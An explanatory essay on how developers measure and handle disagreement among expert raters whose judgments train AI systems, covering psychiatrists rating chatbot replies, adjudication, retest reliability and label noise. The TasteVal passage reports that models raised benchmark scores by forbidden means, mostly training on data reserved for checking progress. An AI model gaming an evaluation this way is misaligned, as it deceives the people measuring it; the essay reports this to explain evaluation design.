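*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, suggests stricter thresholds for agreement when definitions leave no room for judgment and mistakes could do serious harm, and looser ones when the truth is uncertain. When experts rate a reply to a suicidal person, the truth is uncertain and a mistake could be fatal, so there are reasons for both a looser and a stricter threshold. In such a case, a low coefficient is a reason to collect better evidence rather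 than lower the threshold.

A developer can have a second panel repeat the ratings instead of relying on a fixed cut-off for agreement. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) defines a version of kappa that compares each rating from one panel only with ratings from the other. If agreement between the panels is about as high as agreement within them, the developer can treat the panels as interchangeable, even if both figures are modest.

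How much agreement is enough also depends on how the ratings will be used. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists. Single-rater agreement was only moderate. All four raters scored the AI system higher on average, but its lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI system scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons. These ratings are reliable enough to show which the raters preferred overall, but training a model on the score of each consultation would require more reliable ones.

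## What disagreement between experts means

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but a developer also has to know why they disagree, because a remedy that works for one cause of disagreement can make another worse.

### Four causes and their signs

A man writes to a chatbot, "I can't do this any more", and the chatbot asks whether he is thinking of suicide. One therapist gives the reply a 4 for tact and another gives it a 2.

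The second therapist may have read the exchange carelessly and missed something. Or that therapist may score everything more harshly, so that their 2 means the same as the first therapist's 4. The item may also be ambiguous, because the man could be talking about his job or his life, and each therapist may have interpreted him differently. Or the therapists may have different standards, if one thinks a direct question about suicide is kind and the other thinks it is intrusive so early in a conversation.

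| Cause | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A rater gives the same item a different score later | Repeat some items without warning |
| Severity | The gap is similar on every item, and the raters rank items alike | Compare the raters' averages and rankings |
| Ambiguous item | Many raters split on the same items | Add the missing details and ask again |
| Different standards | Raters repeat their own scores, and the splits follow some feature of the items | Ask for reasons, then test new items with and without the feature |

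Showing experts the same item twice is especially useful for testing whether carelessness explains their disagreement. Suppose two therapists sort replies into tactful and tactless, and each gives the same verdict 95% of the time on seeing a reply again. If they shared a standard and differed only through independent errors, they would also agree with each other about 95% of the time. If they agree on only 70% of replies, carelessness can't be the main reason they disagree.

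Experts can also disagree because a rubric is ambiguous. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots against 22 safety criteria. They disagreed mostly about whether a criterion applied to a conversation at all, and the researchers revised the rubric in response.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed badly, and the researchers concluded that this was mainly because they applied different standards. Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practising on examples, three certified psychiatrists independently scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).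 They didn't know which model had written each reply.

The table gives the single-rater ICC, alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
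| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

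The researchers also measured how far, on average, the psychiatrists' scores were from the mean for each reply. The distance was 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and for replies about hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. They find it worrying that experts disagree so much where mistakes are most dangerous. However, the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points. It was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but comparing one of the highest of ten categories with the lowest makes a chance difference more likely to appear significant.

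In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Rater A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Rater C emphasised that people's cultures and circumstances vary and that a chatbot can't know them. The researchers regard all three as legitimate ways to practise psychiatry, and doubt that more calibration would bring the scores closer.

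### Principle or poor calibration?

What the psychiatrists said about boundaries is the best evidence for a difference of principle. Rater C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both rules are clear enough for a person to apply consistently. The researchers have released the data, so readers can check Rater C's account. If it is accurate, most of the 28 replies that Rater C didn't score 2 should contain an explicit reminder.

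But the rubric also contributed to the disagreement. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that suggests seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and has no disclaimer partly fits both, so either score is reasonable. A developer could have asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional when necessary. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most of the answers, even if they still differed about how much a disclaimer matters.

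The researchers interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The positive ICC contradicts this, because this kind of ICC is positive only if the raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together. Here they did so only slightly. Rater C scored much lower overall than the other raters, which is enough to explain the negative alpha.

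The paper also misreads Rater C's scores for harm. It takes the averages of 4.73 and 4.78 to mean that Rater C saw the most potential for harm, and treats this as part of a consistently strict outlook. But in the paper's own rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C saw the least. Read correctly, the scores still fit someone who found the replies safe but inadequate. However, because a strict outlook could explain either reading, the scores are weak evidence for it.

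The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists' explanations may be sincere but wrong, as when the shoppers with the swapped jams explained choices they never made. Each outlook had only one representative, so we can't tell whether Rater A's high scores came from putting safety first or from being lenient. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. Most of the replies were fairly good, so the low ICCs may partly reflect how little the replies differed.

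Larger groups of clinicians have also disagreed. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' behaviour was, with a single-rater ICC of 0.31. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the team behind the three-psychiatrist study later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it unlikely that the original three were just an unusual group. But a conference poll can't establish how much psychiatrists would disagree after thorough calibration.

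*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement on one of the topics that had divided the psychiatrists. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians per conversation, with an alpha of 0.77. They were trained, used a form with 30 specific items, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Their rubric also settled the question on which Raters A and C had disagreed, by giving a middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI.

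All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared habits that other clinicians don't. They still split on a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. Their agreement shows only that they could apply the rubric the same way. A clinician can correctly rate a missing reminder as a minor fault under the rubric while believing it is serious.

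The psychiatrists therefore probably had different standards for boundaries, but the study doesn't show that calibration would have failed. To test this better, researchers could recruit, say, five psychiatrists with each outlook and ask them to state it before rating anything. If people with the same outlook agreed much more with one another than with the rest, outlooks would explain the disagreement. The researchers could then ask everyone to apply Rater A's rule to one set of replies and Rater C's to another. High agreement on both sets would show that the psychiatrists understood the rules and had disagreed only about which to use.

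### When experts agreed about empathy

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own set of questions, for a total of 21 questions. The median kappa between experts, which penalized disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.58. This kind of kappa is usually close to a single-rater ICC, so these experts seem to have agreed about twice as well as the psychiatrists.

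They agreed best about behaviour that anyone can point to in the text.

| Question | Median kappa between experts |
|---|---|
| Did the reply offer practical advice? | 0.77 |
| Did it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 |
| Did the supporter encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 |
| Did the supporter show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 |
| Did the supporter validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 |
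| Did the reply communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 |

The psychiatrists, by contrast, had to estimate how much harm a reply might do and decide what disclaimers a chatbot should give. The items also differed. For three of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues deliberately included conversations that members of the public had rated high, low and in between, so the differences between them were larger and easier for the experts to agree on.

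The choice of experts probably mattered as well. All three communication experts co-authored the paper, and one had trained with another, whereas the researchers who studied the psychiatrists had deliberately recruited people with different orientations. Calibration is an unlikely explanation, because the communication experts received only a brief overview and the questions.

Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less (median kappa 0.33). In one conversation, a supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating the problem as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. When the experts judged a reply dismissive, none of them saw it as supportive in these ways, but at least one crowd worker did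 in 48% of those conversations.

However, the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On six questions for which Kumar and colleagues had these people's own ratings, their median kappa was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. The crowd and the support-seekers may have given similar scores because both were generous. But the experts could also have agreed about what good empathic technique looks like without knowing what makes a person feel understood. A developer has to decide which of these two qualities to train on.

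### Averaging

Averaging experts' scores works well for careless errors, which tend to cancel out. It also works when some raters are harsher than others, if every rater scores every item or the developer corrects for the difference first. When an item is ambiguous, an average can reflect the range of people who might have written the message, but adding the missing details to the item is better.

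The case is less clear when experts have different standards. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a warm reply a 5 and a cautious reply a 1, and another does the reverse. Both give 3.5 to a reply that is fairly warm and fairly cautious. The averages are 3, 3 and 3.5, so training would favour the mixed reply. Kiana Jafari, who led the psychiatrists' study, told Stanford that averaging steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all". That is true here, but the mixed reply is also the only one that neither psychiatrist thinks is terrible. If both had found it muddled and given it a 2, it would have come last. Averaging is riskier when nobody has scored the compromise, because a reward model may predict a score of about 3 for a mixture of two replies that each average 3.

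Averages can also hide whose standard determines the ranking. Rater C gave nearly every reply the same boundary score, so including those scores would lower almost every reply's average equally, and Raters A and B would still mostly determine the ranking. Only the 28 exceptions, which averaged about 3.6, would rise noticeably. Adding hundreds of psychiatrists would make the average stable, but the average would still depend on how many people of each outlook the developer had recruited.

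### Adjudication

Adjudication settles a disagreement by discussion or by a senior expert's decision. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues tested adjudication on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

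Each specialist working alone had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified by that consensus. The three found 88% by majority vote and the remaining 12% only through discussion. These figures assume that the consensus was right, which is plausible here because the damage is physically present in the eye, and one specialist can point to a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that the others have overlooked.

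A separate group of three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the consensus. Missed bulges explained 36% of these cases, and marks such as dust on the lens explained 20%. In another 16%, the doctors disagreed about whether a spot was a bulge or a small bleed.

Some of the retina specialists had also been using a different standard for swelling at the centre of the retina. They had been referring patients with fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the study's protocol set the limit at one. The specialists resolved this easily in discussion because they could consult the protocol. Where the official definitions were too vague, they agreed on more precise ones.

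Better labels also helped the developers measure their progress. When they gave their AI model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. This score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. The improvement was only slight when measured against the majority vote, so developers relying on votes might have thought sharper images hardly mattered. The developers needed adjudicated grades only for the few thousand images they used for tuning and testing, while the 1.6 million training images had cheaper labels.

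*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that adjudication would not have helped the psychiatrists in its study. There may be no correct answer to find; as Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Long discussion could also produce conformity, and a psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible philosophy.

These objections apply when experts disagree because their standards differ, but much less when someone has made a mistake. If one psychiatrist points out that a reply overlooked a hint about pills, the others can check and change their scores without abandoning any principle. A developer can therefore ask everyone who changes a score during adjudication whether they had missed something or were just giving way. The developer can then accept the corrections and keep the original scores of those who gave way.

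### Keeping the spread of ratings

Instead of reducing ten ratings to one, a developer can train on all of them. Suppose seven of ten experts prefer reply A to reply B. A majority label treats A's victory as certain. If the developer uses the share of votes, training instead minimises

−(0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p))

where p is the reward model's predicted chance that an expert prefers A. The expression is lowest when p is 0.7, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a score difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model thereby learns that A is somewhat better, without treating a close decision as a clear one.

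A single score still loses information about who disagreed. If 50 experts who put safety first prefer A, and 50 who put engagement first prefer B, the score difference is zero. It would also be about zero if all 100 had chosen at random. To keep this information, the developer has to record each expert's outlook and predict each group's ratings separately. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further and predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer then chooses the mix of raters that forms the "jury" for a decision.

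This approach makes the choice of standard visible, but someone still has to choose one, because a chatbot can send only one reply at a time. It also needs many raters, since three ratings give only a crude picture of a profession's views. A developer should check that raters can perceive the quality before treating their disagreement as a difference of outlook.

The researchers who studied the psychiatrists also suggest using strong disagreement as a warning, so that the system behaves more cautiously or passes the conversation to a person. Human review seems sensible where it is available. But making the system more cautious whenever experts disagree would favor Rater A's view over that of Rater B, who was concerned that a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat and not try again.

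### Training to one named standard

A developer can also choose one standard, write it down and have every rater apply it, as Bentley and colleagues did. Raters then know what to do, and outsiders can see the standard and object to it. A service for people in crisis might require a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, while an app for practising difficult conversations might not.

Raters would agree just as well about a bad rule if it was clear enough. A single standard can also suit some users much better than others, and a general-purpose chatbot often lacks the information to distinguish them. The developer should record which experts objected to the rule and why, so that it can revisit the choice if users come to harm.

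### Why the developer is asking

The right remedy depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's standard to more items than the developer has time to judge. In the second, evidence, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they have a right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. The last column of the table applies these roles to the remedies above.

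| Role of the raters | Whom to ask | What disagreement suggests | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can apply the developer's standard | Mistakes or unclear instructions | Clarify the standard; the developer decides |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is mistaken, or the fact is hard to establish | Adjudicate, or combine independent judgments |
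| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | People really do differ | Keep the spread of ratings |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | A conflict that needs a fair decision | Vote, perhaps with protection for minorities |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Jury learning is an example of authority, since the developer has to decide whose views count. Mixing conflicting roles in one project causes problems. For example, a developer who recruits raters to represent the public defeats that purpose by then removing those who disagree with the developer.

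Raters can also disagree because their role is unclear. OpenAI's instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Two raters who would agree if they used the same standard may disagree because they are using different ones.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. This takes more work, and the developer must still decide how much weight each quality gets, but it would have helped with the psychiatrists' boundaries factor. Psychiatrists' experience is some evidence on the factual question of whether a reminder that the user is talking to an AI makes a suicidal person less likely to seek help. Whether a chatbot should give the reminder even if some users find it cold is partly a question of values.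 Psychiatrists can explain what is at stake, but three of them don't represent the public, and their average judgment has no special authority to settle the question.

Developers may find it hard to tell whether experts disagree about facts or values, because experts often support a value with a factual claim. They can ask each expert what evidence would change their mind. If Rater C would drop the requirement after learning that reminders made people leave the chat, the disagreement with Rater A is at least partly about facts, and a study could help resolve it. If Rater C would still insist on the reminder because people have a right to know what they are talking to, more ratings from psychiatrists won't resolve the disagreement.

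## Whether judgments hold up over time, with other experts and against outcomes

An agreement coefficient describes one panel scoring one set of items on one occasion. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises Klaus Krippendorff's scheme, which separates three further questions: whether the same person would give the same scores again, whether other people would give the same scores, and whether the scores match a correct standard.

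### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest test of whether a rater's judgments hold up over time is to repeat items they have already judged, without telling them. When raters choose the better of two answers, repeating the pair in reverse order also shows which of them favour whichever answer comes first. Fifty repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency. If a rater gives the same verdict on 40 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

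Raters may remember an item they saw an hour ago, so a developer also needs to have them judge the same items again after weeks or months. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features*, observers described the same breast lumps three times. Agreement between readings (kappa) was 0.77 at one month apart, 0.66 at two months and 0.56 at three months. If the observers had only made independent errors, all three figures would have been about the same. Either memory raised agreement at one month or the observers' standards gradually changed.

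Few researchers in language technology test whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported doing so. They then had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between workers therefore came from individual workers being inconsistent. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary texts.

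Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by comparing how consistently raters repeat their own answers with how well they agree with each other. They expected raters who repeated their own answers but disagreed with each other to hold different views, and raters who also changed their own answers to be judging ambiguous items. Two researchers sorted the texts by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not predict the agreement rates. This was a weak test, because the two researchers agreed poorly with each other on the categories. Repeated questions measure how inconsistent raters are, but a developer needs other evidence, such as the raters' reasons, to explain the inconsistency.

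How consistently experts repeat a judgment also depends on what they are judging. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) had pathologists read 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer. Well-defined cut-offs help. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to judge whether at least 1% of tumour cells carried the protein PD-L1, and they gave the same verdict on a second day 95.9% of the time, although the short gap and the yes-or-no answer made repetition easier.

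Some parts of a judgment can also be more stable than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between rounds (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the episodes began but 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the reader had devised them. A pattern found in one reader may not be general, but developers can check for it. If an editor underlined the same sentence in two rounds but called it sentimental in one and over-explained in the other, the underlining would be safer to train on than the name of the fault.

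### Nine experts and their business proposals

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied judgments for which experts have less concrete evidence to cite. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one point.

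The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores. The percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. With only eight, the true share of unchanged scores could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

The result may also be less bad than it sounds, because no score moved by more than a point. The average squared change is 0.625, and half of that, about 0.31, is the error variance of a single score. If an expert's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between the two rounds would be about 0.7 (1 − 0.31). If the standard deviation is only 0.7 points, the correlation would be about 0.4. Because the correlation depends on the spread of the scores, retest reports should include that spread.

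Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They edited the model with a technique normally used to correct facts inside a model. Given only a description of the expert's background, the edited model matched the expert's score exactly 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one, and the average fell to 26%. Adding examples of the expert's reasoning as well lowered the average to 24%.

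The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so the criteria may describe a later standard or a rationalisation. Another possibility is that the editing technique, which was designed for short facts, worked poorly on longer text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The match also varied between the six qualities that the experts scored.

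| Quality | Match before editing | Average match during editing | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| Market size | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| Specificity | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| Competitive advantage | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Need validity | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Innovativeness | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Lin and colleagues think a reader can judge the top three from the proposal itself, while the others require outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because they elsewhere list it among the qualities that need outside knowledge. The lowest figures are also too low to be explained only by a failure to detect innovativeness, since random guessing would match 10% of scores even on a ten-point scale. The model probably scored proposals consistently too high or too low. A correlation would show whether it at least ranked them as the experts did.

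Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model more broadly, matched the experts' scores 33% of the time on average. The experts matched their own earlier scores 37.5% of the time, so a model may not be able to do much better. However, the experts' scores never changed by more than a point, while the edited model was wrong by two or more points on 42% of scores. The study used nine experts, one task and a model far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so it is better evidence that experts' scores change than of how well a model can learn them.

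### When seeing outputs changes the standard

A rater's scores can also change because the rater now wants something different. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its nine participants graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected.

Some participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model's outputs failed this test, they wanted to require it only of most names. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades, which would have looked like stability in a retest.

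In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own rubrics to real writing found logical flaws in the rubrics and made the description of each score more precise. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and laypeople, but says they may have been reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. If so, different outputs would have led to a different rubric. Outputs also change during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the researchers added criteria as training exposed new weaknesses, including one against padding an answer with needless detail.

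A third round of scoring can help distinguish noise from learning. Suppose an editor scores 40 stories in January and again in April, and 15 scores change. If the changes are noise, they will have little in common, and in July the editor will be about as likely to return to January's score as to repeat April's. If the editor has learned something, most of the changed stories should share a feature, such as ending with a moral, and July's scores should match April's. Even a lasting change may be for the worse. Participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or got used to a model that kept breaking it. To find out which, the developer needs items with known answers, or colleagues who haven't seen the model's outputs to judge the two versions of the rule.

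When the new standard is better, the developer should date the change and have raters rescore older items so that the training data doesn't mix two standards. Iakivchuk (2026), in *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, argues that professional ratings of translations already mix two standards. Iakivchuk separated the ratings that a model had predicted correctly from those it had got wrong, then trained a new model on each group. The model trained on the correctly predicted ratings correctly predicted 91% of new ratings from its own group and 21% from the other. The model trained on the other group correctly predicted 53% from its own group and 15% from the other. But the grouping itself could produce much of this pattern, because one group consists entirely of ratings that contradicted the first model. A more direct test would be to have the translators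 score some of the same translations again.

### Trying a second panel

A developer can check whether the scores depend on which experts were chosen by having a second, separately recruited panel score the same items from the same guideline. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating a rating task both at another time and with another pool of raters, so that researchers can tell which of the two changes the scores.

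*Cross-replication Reliability* applies its between-panel kappa to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Low agreement between panels can mean that they see different things, or just that each panel is noisy. The paper therefore also calculates

adjusted agreement = kappa between panels / √(kappa in one panel × kappa in the other)

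For sadness, kappa was 0.51 within the Mexico City panel, 0.52 within the Budapest panel and 0.47 between them, which gives an adjusted figure of 0.91. For awe, kappa was only about 0.12 within each panel and 0.08 between them, so the adjusted figure is still 0.69. The two panels had a similar idea of awe, but the members of each panel applied it very inconsistently.

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) makes the same kind of correction to experts' ratings of school counselling. A single expert's score for each session correlated at 0.57 with the average of four experts' ratings of helpfulness, and at about 0.86 after the correction for unreliability. All the scores came from the same four experts, so a different group might still disagree with them.

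A panel whose members agree closely can still be wrong. On contentment, kappa was 0.45 among the raters in Mexico City and 0.64 among those in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two groups. Unless they meant different things by the word, at least one panel was consistently wrong about which faces showed contentment. The Kuala Lumpur raters agreed with one another most but did not match the raters in either of the other cities, so a developer who had hired only them would have seen the highest kappa and no sign of a problem. These raters were not experts, and nobody recorded what the people in the videos felt. But experts can make a shared mistake too, as all five professional chick sexers did with the photograph in which a hollow looked like a bulge.

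### Moving to another model's outputs

A panel may rate one model reliably and another unreliably. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the same raters had an alpha of 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a negative alpha for some other models.

Agreement may also be low because the quality had little chance to appear. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 counselling experts rated each conversation between an AI counsellor and an AI client. The single-rater ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales but 0.03 on how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change. The simulated clients were so compliant that there was little resistance to handle. Simulating more resistant clients might have solved this problem, but adding raters would not have.

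A developer should therefore repeat a small agreement study whenever the model changes substantially. If agreement falls, the developer can mix in some of the old model's outputs. If the raters still agree about those, they have probably kept their skill, and the new outputs are either too similar to one another or contain something the raters haven't learned to judge.

### Checking judgments against outcomes

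When an outcome exists, a developer can measure experts' accuracy directly. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers looked at images of 184 melanomas and predicted whether each had grown into the deeper skin. Their predictions matched the pathology reports 67% to 76% of the time. Calling every melanoma invasive would have matched 60% of the time, since 110 of them were. The pathology reports are also expert judgments and may contain errors.

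*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses outcomes to measure part of research "taste", a quality that people usually assess by opinion. Researchers use the word to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures the last two with eight AI research tasks. The model under test describes the experiments to run, and a separate AI coder, the same for every participant, carries them out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and ends with a solution, which a program scores.

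Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coder and limits. Models are compared with the best expert attempt on each task. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). No one votes on whether an experiment was elegant. An earlier benchmark, TASTE, scored such choices against experts' preferences, so a model could do well by sharing the experts' mistakes.

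Outcome measures have problems too. Models sometimes raised their scores by forbidden means, most often by training on data reserved for checking progress, so the researchers had to audit every run. The final score can also miss faults in method. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied by luck and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. And real research seldom has a quick, clean score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is much harder to judge by an outcome.

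A developer could use the same approach to test human raters. Experts would predict which of two proposed experiments will improve a model more, and the developer would then run both. Experts who did no better than chance would not be suitable for rating research proposals, even if they agreed with one another.

### When there is no outcome

Although no program can score a reply for tact, many expert judgments imply something that a developer can check. If a paediatrician marks a reply down because it will frighten parents, the developer can show it to parents and ask whether it does. If a novelist objects that a paragraph is confusing, the developer can ask readers to explain what happened in it. Other checks take longer. If experts score proposals for market size, the developer could keep the scores and compare them with sales years later, though only for proposals that somebody carried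 out.

*Cross-replication Reliability* suggests another check for cases with no correct answer. A small group of trusted experts rates a random sample of the items the main panel rated, and the developer compares agreement within each panel and between the two. If the main panel agrees with itself much more than the trusted experts do, its members may be copying one another or following a crude shortcut, such as rewarding length. If members agree equally well within each panel but the two panels disagree with each other, the panels are probably applying different standards.

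A judgment may pass all these checks and still rest on a preference, such as a liking for understatement. The developer can then train on it as the standard of a particular group of editors and let users choose a different style.

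## How much unreliability training can absorb

Even well-chosen experts make mistakes, and some of those mistakes end up in the training data. Training can tolerate many random mistakes if there are enough labels, but far fewer mistakes that lean in the same direction.

### What random errors do to a preference

Suppose raters compare pairs of short stories. One story in each pair is better, and a rater picks the other by mistake with probability e. The reward model has to learn which features make a story better, such as an ending that leaves the characters' feelings unstated. When just one story in a pair has this kind of ending, that story is better in only a share p of cases, say 60%, because other merits matter too.

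A rater chooses the story with the unstated ending if it is better and the rater is right, or if it is worse and the rater is wrong:

observed share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

An error rate of e multiplies the feature's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 10%, a true share of 60% appears as 58%. With an error rate of 50%, the ratings are random and the lead disappears.

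As long as e is below one half, stories with the feature still win most of their comparisons with stories that lack it, so a reward model with enough data ranks the stories correctly. However, their scores are closer together than they would be without rater errors. If one kind of story is better than another in 88% of pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of 2. With an error rate of 18%, raters choose that kind only 74% of the time, and the fitted difference falls to about 1.1. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when one answer is always better, a standard reward model gives it only a 1 − e probability of being preferred. Smaller score differences weaken the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a developer can offset this by lowering τ.

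### From kappa to the error rate

A developer rarely knows e but can measure how often raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − e)² + e². If each answer is correct half the time, chance agreement is one half, so

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

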